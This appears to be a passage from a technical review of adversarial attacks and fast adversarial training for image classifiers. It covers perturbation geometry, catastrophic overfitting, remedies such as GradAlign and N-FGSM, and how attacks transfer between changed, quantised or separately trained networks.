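No bound of the form "a constant times $D$" can hold for the maximiser once $s$ exceeds 1. Return to the loss $\tfrac12L\delta_1^2+\eta\delta_1+\kappa\delta_2$ and first set $\eta=0$. On the boundary of the ball, $\delta_1^2=\varepsilon^2-\delta_2^2$, so the loss is $\tfrac12L(\varepsilon^2-\delta_2^2)+\kappa\delta_2$. For $s>1$ it peaks at $\delta_2=\kappa/L=\varepsilon/s$, and the maximisers are

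$$\Big(\pm\varepsilon\sqrt{1-1/s^2},\ \ \varepsilon/s\Big).$$

These two peaks are equally high. A tiny positive $\eta$ makes the right-hand peak slightly higher, and a tiny negative $\eta$ does the same for the left-hand peak. Changing the sign of $\eta$ therefore moves the maximiser by about $2\varepsilon\sqrt{1-1/s^2}$, however small $\eta$ is. This distance is $0.28\varepsilon$ at $s=1.01$, $0.83\varepsilon$ at $s=1.1$ and $1.73\varepsilon$ at $s=2$.

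When $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\kappa=4$ and $L=50$, so that $s=1.25$, changing $\eta$ from 0.001 to −0.001 moves the best perturbation from about $(0.06,\ 0.08)$ to $(-0.06,\ 0.08)$, a turn of 74 degrees. The FGM perturbation turns by only 0.03 degrees.

An attacker sees more of this instability with more iterations. With steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from zero, the two attacks reach the boundary after four steps, at nearly the same point. The sideways gap then grows by about 5 per cent per step. The angle between the attacks is 0.2 degrees after 20 steps, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the direction was stable, but the angle is about 17 degrees after 100 steps and nearly 74 degrees after 200.

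Starting away from the centre can remove the effect. If both attacks begin at $(0.03,\ 0)$, the initial sideways gradient is about 1.5, far larger than $\eta$. Both climb to the right-hand peak, and the weight change moves that peak by only about 0.00009. The threshold therefore applies to the highest point in the ball and to attacks that start near a dividing line between peaks. Two attacks from a shared starting point can stay close at much larger $s$ if they climb the same peak and the loss is not too sharply curved there.

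The loss is also far more stable than the direction. Each maximiser raises the loss by 0.41006 on its own network, and reusing the old perturbation after the sign of $\eta$ changes still raises it by 0.40994. Xiao and colleagues use a general version of this fact, which is that a small change in the weights only slightly changes the worst-case difference between two classes' scores, even if the perturbation that attains it changes abruptly.

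### How often is $s$ below 1?

For confident predictions, the condition is very strict. With cross-entropy, the floor cannot exceed $\ell(x)/\varepsilon$, so $s$ is at least $\varepsilon^2L/\ell(x)$, and $s<1$ requires

$$L<\frac{\ell(x)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At the CIFAR-10 attack power of 2.44, $L$ must be below 0.0017 for an input that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99. Even at a loss of 2.30, which is the loss of a ten-class network that is guessing, $L$ would have to be below 0.39. A ReLU network has no finite $L$. Mądry and colleagues found separate peaks in maximum-norm balls, which suggests, but does not prove, that a single peak is also unusual in Euclidean balls at typical attack powers.

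Small attacks on untrained networks are a more favourable case. Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gradient of their wide random network does not vanish anywhere in a small enough ball. The attack therefore keeps making progress until it reaches the ball's boundary, where there are no saddle points to stall it.

In effect, they prove a lower bound on the gradient's size instead of assuming one, but they assume that the network's prediction error stays away from zero throughout the ball. This assumption matters because the gradient of their squared loss is proportional to the error. The theorem also requires at least on the order of $d^{5/2}$ hidden units for $d$ inputs, or about 17 million for a 784-pixel image, ignoring an unspecified constant.

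Part of the proof replaces each projected step with a step along the surface of the ball. For a step of length $\alpha$, this changes the result by at most $4\alpha^2/\varepsilon$, so the approximation is good when the steps are much shorter than $\varepsilon$. At the common setting $\alpha=\varepsilon/4$, this bound is as large as the step, so the proof describes attacks with much smaller steps than most testers use.

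Deng and colleagues also found that scaling down the inputs and $\varepsilon$ by the same factor makes the attack converge faster and brings the local maxima closer together. A smaller ratio $s$ could explain this, since halving $\varepsilon$ halves $s$ if the weights stay the same and $L$ and $\kappa$ barely change. The benefit would disappear if the first layer's weights doubled to compensate, because the network would then compute the same function of the original image. $L$ would be four times as large and $\kappa$ twice as large, so $s$ would return to its old value.

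## When one-step and many-step directions agree in trained networks

With the weights fixed, single-step and multi-step attacks point the same way as long as the gradient's direction stays the same throughout the norm ball. Training can end this agreement within a few hundred weight updates. A network trained on single-step attacks then loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step ones.

### Gradient alignment

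Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the agreement by gradient alignment, the average over inputs of

$$\cos\big(g(x),\,g(x+\eta)\big),$$

where each entry of the noise $\eta$ is uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball, and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular.

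The ratio $s$ sets a lower limit on the alignment. For $s<1$, the gradient turns by at most $\arcsin(s)$ within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, so the cosine is at least $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, or 0.87 at $s=0.5$. Under the maximum norm, $s$ uses the Euclidean length of the noise instead of $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, that length is about 1.00.

For short steps, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give an approximation. If $H$ is the input Hessian and the attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, then

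$$1-\cos\theta\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient. Doubling the step therefore costs four times as much alignment. With a unit vector $v$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is at most $s^2/2$, which agrees with the exact limit when $s$ is small.

A measured average alignment also gives a lower bound on $s$. An average of 0.95 requires $s$ to be at least 0.31, and an average of 0.05 requires it to be about 1 or more. Alignment can still be high when $s$ is large, because random noise in a high-dimensional space has only a small component along any single direction. For example, with the loss $\kappa\delta_1+\tfrac12L\delta_2^2$, 3,072 inputs and $s=2$, noise of length $\varepsilon$ typically changes $\delta_2$ by only $\varepsilon/55$. This turns the gradient by about 2 degrees,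 so the alignment is above 0.999, yet the best perturbation in the ball is 60 degrees away from the FGM step.

In practice, the random-noise measure works better than this example suggests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it correlated very closely with the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations in all their experiments. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients before and after the attack step, which tests the direction the attack actually takes. Training already computes nearly everything this comparison needs, so it adds almost no computation.

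Mehouachi and Jabari point out that, under the Euclidean norm, the FGM perturbation already solves the equation for a resting point of the multi-step attack if the gradient at the end of the FGM step still points exactly along the step. That perturbation may still not be the best one, as the earlier example with loss $\delta_1+20\delta_2^2$ showed. Their sufficient condition for convergence to a solution is in effect $2s<1$, twice as strict as the threshold in the previous section.

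Agreement is weaker for sign attacks. In the Gaussian model used earlier for sign flips, an alignment of 0.95 (18 degrees) gives a cosine of only 0.80 (37 degrees) between the two sign vectors.

### Restarting the attack from random points

Mądry and colleagues provide the classic evidence that an attack can reach a consistent loss without a consistent direction. In the restart experiments described earlier, the final losses clustered tightly although the perturbations were nearly perpendicular. The losses clustered this way for both normally and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and were much lower after adversarial training.

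The perturbations were separate peaks of the loss. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations lay more than 90 degrees from the gradient at the clean image, and larger perturbations correlated less with that gradient, as expected if the ratio $s$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

The distances between the peaks were close to those between random points in the cube, about 1.42 on CIFAR-10 for $\varepsilon=8/255$. Two perpendicular corner perturbations would be 2.46 apart. If the angles are measured from the clean image, the perturbations must be only about 0.58 times as long as a corner perturbation, so many pixels must have stopped short of their limits. Some of these pixels may have had zero gradient and stayed at their random starting values. They would increase the distances between peaks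 without affecting the loss, and some of the variety in direction would be noise from the random start.

These results support using multi-step attacks to estimate the highest loss in the ball, since one run gives nearly the same estimate as many. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't exclude a rare, much higher peak that gradient steps seldom reach.

### Catastrophic overfitting

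In January 2020, single-step adversarial training had a poor reputation, because networks trained on FGSM often had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it could work and named the way it fails: catastrophic overfitting. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

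| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training took about 12 minutes with one step and 69 with seven. The two failed networks' accuracy looks normal on clean images, and networks that fail this way have higher than normal accuracy on FGSM examples. PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves performance on the training data intact.

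At the start of training, the gradients are well aligned and FGSM is nearly as strong as PGD. In a run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, gradient alignment was initially 0.85, and the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5 per cent before the failure.

Next, the gradient direction starts to change within the perturbation ball while accuracy still looks normal. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment with frequent checkpoints. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. One pass through the data takes about 380 batches, so a researcher who checks once per pass can miss the whole decline in cosine. In a run by Teymourian and colleagues, alignment began to fall at batch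 3,775, and the two accuracies visibly separated at about batch 3,825.

Then comes the collapse. In Pan's main run, PGD accuracy fell from 44 to 11 per cent within 100 batches and the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the whole change in a single pass, around the 23rd:

| Measurement on the test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
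| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM accuracy can rise this far because training lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. The loss can still curve between the clean image and the end of the step, as in the earlier one-number loss $\delta-5\delta^2$, where a step of 0.2 passes over the peak. Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern in a collapsed network trained at $8/255$, whose FGSM accuracy dropped sharply for steps of $2/255$ and was high again at $6/255$. Wong and colleagues found that successful PGD perturbations tend to stop inside the cube on a collapsed network but cluster near the cube's boundary on a healthy one.

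Once FGSM examples are harmless, the network is in effect training on clean data. In Pan's run, clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent during the collapse. A weak multi-step test can also miss the damage. The collapsed network kept 86 per cent accuracy against three PGD steps of $2/255$, but ten steps broke it. Starting from the clean image, three such steps move at most $6/255$, so they can't reach the boundary.

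### What the onset depends on

Attack power has the clearest effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM training worked up to $\varepsilon=6/255$. A random start with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ extended this to $9/255$, but at $10/255$ accuracy under PGD was zero. A second gradient step raises the limit further but does not remove it. Training on two PGD steps gave 48.4 per cent accuracy under PGD at $8/255$ but only 9.9 per cent on average at $16/255$, where the standard deviation of 14 points shows that some runs stayed robust and others did not. Training on ten steps gave 33.2 per cent at $16/255$.

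The critical $\varepsilon$ varies with the data and the training schedule. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the training methods performed alike only up to $4/255$. The results on ImageNet conflict. At $6/255$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 20.6 per cent for plain FGSM and 0.1 per cent with a random start, while a table in Mehouachi and Jabari has 0.08 per cent for plain FGSM and 16.5 per cent with a random start. Unlike Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks, those in the table started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also could not repeat their runs with other random seeds. Neither result is good evidence about which attack fails first on large images.

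The table from Wong and colleagues shows that step size has an effect even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. They argued that random starts help by making perturbations more varied, so that they fill the cube instead of sitting at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation used in training onto a corner. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent with this restriction and 50.5 per cent without it, so the added variety is not necessary when the attack takes ten steps.

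They proposed that random starts help by making the perturbation shorter. With clipping, the root-mean-square length of a random-start perturbation, as a fraction of FGSM's, is

$$\sqrt{\frac13+\frac{t^2}{2}-\frac{t^3}{6}},\qquad t=\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 0.82 at $t=1$, 0.89 at $t=1.25$ and 1 at $t=2$, the setting at which random starts failed. For $\varepsilon=8/255$ and a step of $10/255$, the length matches that of a plain FGSM step of $7/255$. Training with that shorter step gave 45.4 per cent accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6 per cent with a random start, while full-length FGSM gave 36.4 per cent. All three figures come from training stopped before any collapse.

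The noise from the random start must also help in some way other than shortening the perturbations. If plain FGSM fails at $7/255$, multiplying the perturbation length by 0.89 should move the failure to just below $8/255$. But training with a random start still worked at $9/255$, where its perturbations were about as long as those of plain FGSM at $8/255$.

Smoothness is harder to vary directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any $\varepsilon$, so the near-zero values must come from training. They also produced the collapse in a network with only four filters, at $\varepsilon=10/255$. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

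The collapse also occurs without the sign step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with one step of DeepFool, an attack designed to reach the nearest boundary between labels. Mehouachi and Jabari saw no collapse in Euclidean training, but they used a Euclidean $\varepsilon$ of $32/255$, or about 0.125. A maximum-norm perturbation with $\varepsilon=8/255$ can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so their comparison changes the maximum length by a factor of nearly 14 as well as the norm.

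### Penalties on turning gradients

The most direct remedy adds lost alignment to the training loss. GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds

$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(g(x),\,g(x+\eta))\big)$$

to the usual loss on FGSM examples, averaged over the batch. A curvature penalty instead adds $\lambda\|g(x+\delta^{\mathrm{FGSM}})-g(x)\|_2^2$, and a simpler penalty adds $\lambda\|g(x)\|_2^2$. They combined each one with FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

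| Addition to FGSM training | $\varepsilon=8/255$ | $\varepsilon=16/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient length penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| Curvature penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| Alignment penalty | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten PGD steps instead of FGSM | 50.0% | 33.2% |

The ratio $s$ plausibly explains the order. A curvature penalty reduces the change in the gradient, which is the numerator of $s$. A length penalty shrinks the gradient itself, which also lowers the denominator, so the direction need not become more stable. Results with the length penalty at $16/255$ varied by 11 points between runs. The alignment penalty acts only on the angle.

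Alignment alone does not make a network robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied the penalty without FGSM examples, resistance to attack hardly improved. The penalty also requires differentiating through a gradient, so training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Methods such as ELLE, which penalise departures from local linearity in the loss, need less computation.

### Changing the noise or the step

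N-FGSM, introduced by de Jorge and colleagues, adds noise from a wider range than $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ and does not clip the result back to the cube, so its perturbations are longer than FGSM's. With noise from $[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$ and a step of $\varepsilon$, for example, they would be about 1.5 times as long. The method's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore further evidence against an explanation based on length alone.

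Other methods shorten the step only when the loss curves too much. Let $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. For a quadratic loss, a step $\alpha p$ changes the gradient to $g'=g+\alpha Hp$, and the loss along $p$ peaks at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

if the denominator is positive. In the one-number example $\delta-5\delta^2$, a trial step of 0.05 halves the gradient from 1 to 0.5, and the formula gives $0.05/0.5=0.1$, the true peak. SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses this formula with a fixed numerator and caps the step at $2\varepsilon$. It averages the estimate over earlier batches to avoid extra gradient computations, then draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value of each pixel.

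On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its cap for almost the whole run, which suggests that curvature was rarely a problem. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it changed throughout training. SORA kept 35.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, against 1.9 per cent for N-FGSM and 0.4 per cent for FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues credit both varied perturbations and adaptive steps, but the adaptive steps mattered more in their PathMNIST experiments. Removing them cut PGD accuracy from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent, while removing the random draw cut it only to 45.4 per cent.

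Golgooni and colleagues drop small gradient entries, whose signs are the most likely to flip when the gradient turns. An $\ell_p$ step with $p$ between 2 and infinity shrinks those entries instead. Mehouachi and Jabari found no single $p$ that suits every dataset. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, training at $p=2$ or 4 was stable but gave only 20 to 40 per cent accuracy under PGD. CIFAR-10 training collapsed somewhere between $p=16$ and 32, and CIFAR-100 training collapsed at $p=16$ and above.

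They therefore choose $p$ separately for each image. They use a first-order formula to find the $p$ that makes the angle between the attack and the gradient slightly smaller than the sign vector's angle, by a chosen fraction $\beta$. For a gradient with Gaussian entries, the formula gives $p\approx143$ at $\beta=0.01$ and $p\approx16$ at $\beta=0.1$. A gradient dominated by a few entries makes a wider angle with its sign vector and usually gets a lower $p$. On ImageNet at $6/255$, the method kept 19.8 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.1 per cent for N-FGSM.

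### Results under one protocol

Papers on these remedies use different networks and schedules, so their figures are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same 18-layer networks, 100 passes through the data and $\varepsilon=8/255$. Pan later added a new method under the same protocol. These are average accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
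|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| ELLE (linearity penalty) | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| ZeroGrad (drops small entries) | 45.9% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| N-FGSM (larger noise) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign (alignment penalty) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET (removes label information from the attack's starting point) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
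| Pan's method (output penalties and weight resets) | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Mehouachi and Jabari report 49.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark, after adding a noisy start and a term that rewards consistent outputs to their adaptive steps. The best single-step methods therefore match multi-step training at this attack power, and they are faster. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM took 32 minutes and LIET 43, compared with 117 for multi-step training. GradAlign took 94 minutes, so it loses most of the time saving that motivates single-step training.

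The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still score well. This is why plain FGSM gets 37 per cent instead of zero. Some of these hidden failures show up as a large spread between runs. ELLE's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 25 points over three runs, which would fit two runs near 47 per cent and one near 3.

### Disputed causes

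Researchers agree that alignment collapses along with PGD accuracy, but not on whether the loss of alignment causes the failure. The strongest evidence that it does is that penalising misalignment prevents the collapse, even at $\varepsilon=32/255$. The early drop in alignment is also consistent with a causal role, although it could be just an early symptom.

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the network's scores at the two points instead of its gradients, and got better results than GradAlign in half the training time. They then found that adding noise to the images was enough without the alignment term. These results weaken the gradient explanation but do not refute it, since noise may improve alignment indirectly. They do show that training need not target gradients.

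*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that successful runs also begin to collapse but then recover. Plain FGSM training worked without random starts when it included a few batches of PGD each time a collapse began. Mehouachi and Jabari attribute collapse to gradients concentrated in a few entries, because their measures of concentration change sharply when collapse begins, but the timing alone doesn't establish whether the concentration is a cause or an effect.

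Pan proposes that the weights drift because the training loss barely changes as PGD accuracy falls. A running average of recent weights kept 44 to 46 per cent PGD accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but removed about 70 per cent or more of the PGD accuracy. Pan's method resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. With resets, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without them. Four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate, and resets did not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also drift.

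Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. In their account, the FGSM perturbation carries a weak pattern that identifies the correct label, so the network learns to classify by that pattern instead of resisting the perturbation. Their remedies include fine-tuning a collapsed network and penalising unusually large weights. The four-filter network is at least consistent with the second remedy, since the filter responsible for its collapse grew much larger than the other three.

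## Using an attack on a network that has since changed

A perturbation computed on one set of weights may still work after the weights change, even if a recomputed perturbation would point in a different direction. Researchers have tested this on weight changes ranging from a single training step to a separately trained network.

### How much of the attack survives

If the loss is close to linear within the Euclidean ball, and the new network's input gradient $g'$ is at an angle $\theta$ to the old one, a recomputed single-step attack raises the new network's loss by about $\varepsilon\|g'\|_2$. The old perturbation raises it by about $\varepsilon\|g'\|_2\cos\theta$. It therefore keeps about 98 per cent of the increase when the angle is 10 degrees, 87 per cent at 30 degrees and half at 60 degrees.

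After a network changes, an old sign perturbation can remain more effective than the change in the attack's direction suggests. In the Gaussian model used earlier, a random shift as large as the gradient turns the sign attack by 60 degrees, but the old perturbation still achieves 71 per cent of the linear gain of a new one. In this model, that share equals the cosine between the old and new gradients.

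Tsai and colleagues bound how much the gap between two labels' scores can move when a network's weights change. The bounds hold at any fixed input, so they can show that an old adversarial example is still misclassified. If only the last layer changes, by at most 0.01 per weight, the gap moves by at most 0.02 times the sum of that layer's inputs. If those inputs add up to 20, the limit is 0.4, so an adversarial example on which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by more than 0.4 stays misclassified, even if a new attack would perturb the input differently.

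### One training step to the next

Adversarial training normally computes a new attack after every weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of this computation by getting the input gradient from the same backward pass as the weight gradient, which adds almost no work. The method updates the weights with the weight gradient and the perturbation with a sign step of length $\varepsilon$ along the input gradient. By the time the network trains on the new perturbation, its weights have changed by one update.

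To give each image several attack steps, the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and makes $m$ times fewer passes through the data. It also carries the final perturbation over to the next batch, which contains different images. The carried-over values soon disappear, because two sign steps in the same direction take any entry to its limit. But with $m=2$, half of all weight updates use a perturbation made for other images, compared with an eighth at $m=8$. This may partly explain the weak result for $m=2$ on CIFAR-10:

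| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 20 PGD steps | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven new PGD steps per batch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With $m=8$, training on slightly outdated perturbations gave about the same robustness as training on new ones, in a seventh of the time. Wong and colleagues still considered the method slow because it took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10.

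### One epoch to the next

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, reused perturbations over a longer interval, from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. To test whether old attacks would still work, they first saved copies of a network at the end of three consecutive epochs, attacked each copy, and applied the perturbations to the network from the following epoch. For comparison, they also attacked three networks trained in the same way from different random seeds.

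On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the transfer ratio was above 0.93 for all three earlier copies, whether it was calculated from errors or losses. The separately trained networks had lower ratios. The paper defines each ratio with the source network's figure in the numerator, which is presumably a mistake because it would make higher ratios mean worse transfer.

They then started each epoch's attack from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs reached the same loss as 12 steps on the final network. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched 35 steps on the final network. All but the last of these single steps used gradients from older weights, so the old gradients were about as effective as new ones.

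Reuse works less well early in training, when the weights change fast. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues therefore discarded the saved perturbations every ten epochs. Random cropping and flipping also moved the pixels between epochs, which misaligned the images with their saved perturbations. Moving the perturbations along with the pixels raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 42.6 to 51.0 per cent.

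Training with one reused step per batch took 134 minutes and gave 51.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 2,027 minutes and 47.1 per cent for standard training with ten new steps. Reuse explains only part of this fifteenfold reduction in training time. The new method took only 690 minutes even with ten steps per batch, so about a factor of three must come from something else, probably a shorter training schedule.

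Reuse was less successful with TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. One reused step gave 54.5 per cent accuracy, against 56.6 per cent for ten new steps. The reused step attacked the correct label, which is fixed. With TRADES's usual attack loss, which pushes the output away from the network's own clean prediction, accuracy was only 52.1 per cent. That prediction changes as the weights change, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that perturbations carry over better when the attack's objective stays the same.

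### Deliberate changes to the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, studied how the adversarial loss changes as a network's weights move along a random direction. They scaled each filter of that direction to the norm of the matching filter in the network and ran a new PGD attack at every point along the line. Two earlier groups had reused one set of adversarial examples made on the original network. Wu and colleagues argue that this severely underestimates the loss, because the examples were not made for the network being tested.

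If the attacks find the true maximum loss, fixed examples can underestimate the changed network's maximum but never overestimate it, because the old perturbation is still permitted. When loss is plotted against the weights, the curves for fixed and recomputed examples meet at the original weights, and if both are smooth, they also have the same slope there. The error therefore appears in the curvature, which such a plot is meant to show.

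For example, suppose the loss is linear in the input, with gradient $(1,\,t)$, where $t$ measures the weight change. The Euclidean perturbation computed at $t=0$ is $(\varepsilon,\,0)$. It raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ at every $t$, so its plot against $t$ is flat. An attack recomputed at each $t$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which curves upwards and reaches about $1.12\varepsilon$ at $t=0.5$.

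Wu and colleagues recomputed the examples and found a pattern that the earlier groups had missed. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robustness on test images peaked at epoch 103. Until then, the loss curves were flat and the network was almost as robust on test images as on training images. Afterwards, the curves steepened as the gap in robustness grew to 41 percentage points by the end of training.

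The effect of a weight change depended far more on its direction than on its size. Random changes barely raised the adversarial loss of a trained network until they were about as large as the weights. A change of 0.5 per cent per layer, chosen to raise the loss, had a much larger effect. The bounds in earlier sections have to cover such worst cases, which is one reason they are so loose for typical changes.

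Wu and colleagues turned these harmful weight changes into a training method. By default, it generates adversarial examples against the original weights, finds a small weight change that raises the loss on those examples, and computes the training update from the same examples on the changed weights. Recomputing the examples and the weight change for extra rounds improved robustness only slightly. Fixed examples therefore seem adequate for weight changes of about 1 per cent or less, though they can distort a plot that covers larger changes.

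### Compressed copies

Engineers often shrink a trained network before running it on a small device. Quantisation stores its numbers at lower precision, and pruning removes some of its weights. The compressed copy usually gives the same answers, but an attack computed on the original may be less effective against it.

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, made 16-bit and 8-bit integer copies of three small 32-bit image networks after training. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 versions were almost equally accurate, at 88.3, 88.2 and 87.5 per cent. The table gives their accuracy on adversarial examples made for the 32-bit version. The Carlini–Wagner attack, like DeepFool, looks for a small perturbation that just changes the label. The second column divides each attack's total change by the number of entries it altered:

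| Attack | Average change per entry | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean | 0.0010 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0031 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, maximum norm | 0.0044 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The two attacks that made the smallest changes transferred badly, while the other two transferred almost completely. PGD examples were equally effective on the 32-bit and 16-bit versions at every attack power tested.

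Rounding of the input probably explains much of the 8-bit column, because the experiment also converted the adversarial images to the copy's precision. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit step is 0.0039, and rounding to the nearest step removes any change smaller than about 0.002. The average DeepFool change is only half that size. The 16-bit steps are much too fine to remove the changes this way, so the 16-bit losses more likely come from examples that were barely across the boundary between two labels. A tiny change in the network can return such an example to the correct side.

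Costa and Pinto also blame gradient misalignment, but the cosine between gradients predicted transfer poorly in their experiments. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the gradients of the 32-bit version and each integer copy was 0.00, yet AutoAttack and PGD examples transferred almost perfectly. For a network that recognises coffee-plant diseases, the cosine was 0.99, but DeepFool examples that reduced the 32-bit version's accuracy to 2.3 per cent left the 8-bit copy with 40.6 per cent.

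The zero may be an artefact. In a separate estimate, 70 per cent of the gradient entries for the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network were exactly zero. If many whole gradients were zero, their cosines would be undefined, and software that records undefined cosines as zero would lower the average.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, report that attacks transfer very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and give gradient misalignment as one of the explanations. They quantised during training instead of rounding a finished network, so the two kinds of network probably differed by much more than rounding errors.

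Pruning seems to matter less. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes applying adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 to other architectures, before and after pruning. The pruned versions were about as vulnerable as the originals.

### Separately trained networks

For networks trained from different random starting weights, which the theory of small weight changes does not cover, the evidence is mostly experimental.

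Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared four ImageNet networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starts, the third was an Inception v3 with ELU activations, and the fourth was the larger Inception v4. They used a maximum-norm budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are averages over all four source networks and all twelve pairs of different networks:

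| Attack | Error on the source network | Error on other networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 54% |
| Iterative, away from the correct label | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | Over 99% | 31% | 12% |

The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source network that also fooled the other network. By this measure, single-step attacks transferred much better than iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to one network's weights, but they did not test this.

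Their choice of measure enlarges the gap. FGSM fails on many images, and those on which it succeeds are probably easier to attack on any network. Counting errors on all images removes this selection effect and leaves a gap of five points between FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack. When the first of the two ordinary copies of Inception v3 was used to attack the second, the errors were almost equal, at 52 and 51 per cent. But if an answer counts as correct whenever the right label is among the network's top five guesses, the average errors on other networks still differ, at 26 per cent for FGSM and 17 per cent for the untargeted iterative attack.

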